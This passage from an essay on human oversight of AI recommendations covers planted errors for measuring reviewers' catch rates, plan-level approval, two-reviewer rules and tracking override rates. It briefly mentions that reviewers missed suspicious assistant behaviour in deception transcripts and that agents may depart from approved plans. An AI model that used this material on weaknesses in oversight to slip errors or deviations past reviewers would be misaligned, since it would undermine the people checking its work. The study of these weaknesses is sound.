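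Planting errors also lets an organisation measure the share of errors that reviewers catch. Otherwise, it would have to estimate that share by establishing the right answer in a large number of cases. Companies that pay people to label data routinely mix in questions with known answers, and they use the results to screen workers and set bonuses. In airport baggage screening, software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener learns that it was artificial after spotting or missing it.

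A few planted errors aren't enough to measure C. A reviewer who truly catches half of all errors has a 17% chance of catching seven or more out of ten. Suppose an organisation wants to know whether a reviewer's catch rate is 50% or 70%. It is willing to be wrong about 5% of the time if the true rate is 50%, and 20% of the time if it is 70%. The number of planted errors it needs is approximately

n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.5)]² ≈ 37

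where 1.645 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to those two risks. In practice, the reviewer passes by catching at least 24 of the 37. Comparing two reviewers, or one reviewer under two arrangements, takes about 74 planted errors for each, because both rates are then uncertain.

If planted errors make up 1% of cases, a reviewer has to handle about 3,700 cases to see 37 of them. An organisation could pool the results of several reviewers to get an answer sooner, but it would then learn only their average. An AI that is right 99% of the time would also take about 3,700 cases to make 37 natural errors, and someone would have to find the right answer in every case.

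A catch rate measured with planted errors applies only to errors like the planted ones. A screener who spots nearly every artificial gun might still miss an unfamiliar kind of bomb, and a reviewer who catches wrong dates might miss a subtly biased judgement. Planting errors may also raise the catch rate, because people searching for something tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. If an AI errs in 1% of cases and the organisation plants errors in another 5%, reviewers meet about six times as many errors as before and may become more careful. This helps while the planting continues, but a catch rate measured during one week of testing will probably overstate the rate for the rest of the year.

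A reviewer could also pass the test by rejecting everything, so the organisation has to measure F as well, using cases where it knows the recommendation is right. It also has to keep any planted errors that reviewers miss from reaching a patient or customer.

### Fewer and larger decisions

A reviewer who approves 1,000 commands in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. If the AI grouped the same work into 40 plans, the reviewer would have 12 minutes for each. Claude Code's users rejected plans far more readily than single commands, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

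Reviewing larger units can also reveal errors that don't show up in the parts. Xu and colleagues had the AI split each question into about nine smaller ones and pass those it was unsure of to people. This raised accuracy on some tasks, including by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, but not on the deception transcripts. For those, the AI's smaller questions were about the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, so nobody was asked whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

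Approving a plan doesn't protect against an agent that departs from it or makes a mistake while carrying it out. An organisation would still want a separate approval for the few irreversible actions, such as deleting a database. If these requests for approval are rare, reviewers may be less likely to approve them by habit.

### Adding a second reviewer

Adding a second reviewer can raise or lower the share of errors caught, depending on the rule for combining the two decisions. Suppose two independent reviewers each catch 50% of the AI's errors and wrongly override 5% of its correct recommendations. If either can override the AI, together they catch 75% of errors and wrongly override nearly 10% of correct recommendations. If both must agree, those rates fall to 25% and 0.25%. The first rule suits cases where a missed error is disastrous, and the second suits cases where overriding a correct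 recommendation does serious harm.

A cheaper arrangement is to have one person judge each case without seeing the AI's answer. If the person and the AI disagree, a second person, who sees neither answer, breaks the tie. The table applies this to our example of an AI that is right in 90% of cases and reviewers who are right in 80%, with independent errors. For selective automation, it uses the earlier figures, in which the AI is 95% accurate in 800 cases and 70% accurate in the other 200, which go to people.

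| Arrangement | C | F | Human readings | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer sees every recommendation, switching share 0.39 | 49% | 12% | 1,000 | 839 |
| Selective automation, one person decides the difficult cases | 48% | 3% | 200 | 920 |
| Second person breaks ties in all cases | 64% | 4% | 1,260 | 928 |
| Second person breaks ties in the difficult cases only | 38% | 0.6% | 276 | 933 |

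The last arrangement gets the most decisions right with little human work, but it lets 62 of the AI's 100 errors through. If those errors could kill someone, breaking ties in all cases would be better, since it lets through only 36.

The table optimistically assumes that people do as well on the cases that the AI gets wrong as on any others. Suppose instead that each reviewer is right in 80% of all cases but in only half of those that the AI gets wrong. Having a second person break every tie would then correct 25 errors and spoil 25 right answers, bringing the total only to 900, the same as the AI alone.

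There is some evidence that several people do better than one. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the majority answer of a small group was right 49.9% of the time, compared with 43.5% for individuals. But these people saw neither a recommendation nor one another's answers. A second reviewer who sees that the AI and a colleague have both approved a case may defer to them, or assume that the colleague has already checked it.

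### Watching many cases at once

An organisation can notice patterns that no single reviewer could. Suppose 20 doctors each review ten cases a day and normally override 10% of the recommendations. If the AI breaks down and the override rate doubles, each doctor makes about two overrides a day instead of one, which few would find strange. Across all 200 cases, overrides rise from about 20 to about 40. Chance alone would rarely push the daily total above 30, so the organisation could detect the change within a day. It would then have to examine the cases to find out whether the AI or the doctors had changed.

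The rise in overrides would be smaller if reviewers accepted wrong recommendations, as many doctors did in the heart-sound trial. Recording reviewers' own answers before they see the recommendation would be more sensitive. That may be a better reason to have them answer first than any effect on their final decisions.

Automated cases produce no overrides, so the organisation has to look for the AI's errors by sending a random sample of these cases to people who can't see its answers. If the AI shows 95% confidence in each of 200 sampled cases, it should be wrong in about ten. If careful checking finds 20 errors, the AI has probably become overconfident and should decide fewer cases alone. Checking the sample also gives reviewers practice at working without the AI. Prasanna Tambe, who hosted Cachon and Moehring's discussion for Wharton Human AI Research, recommends such practice to maintain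 their skills.
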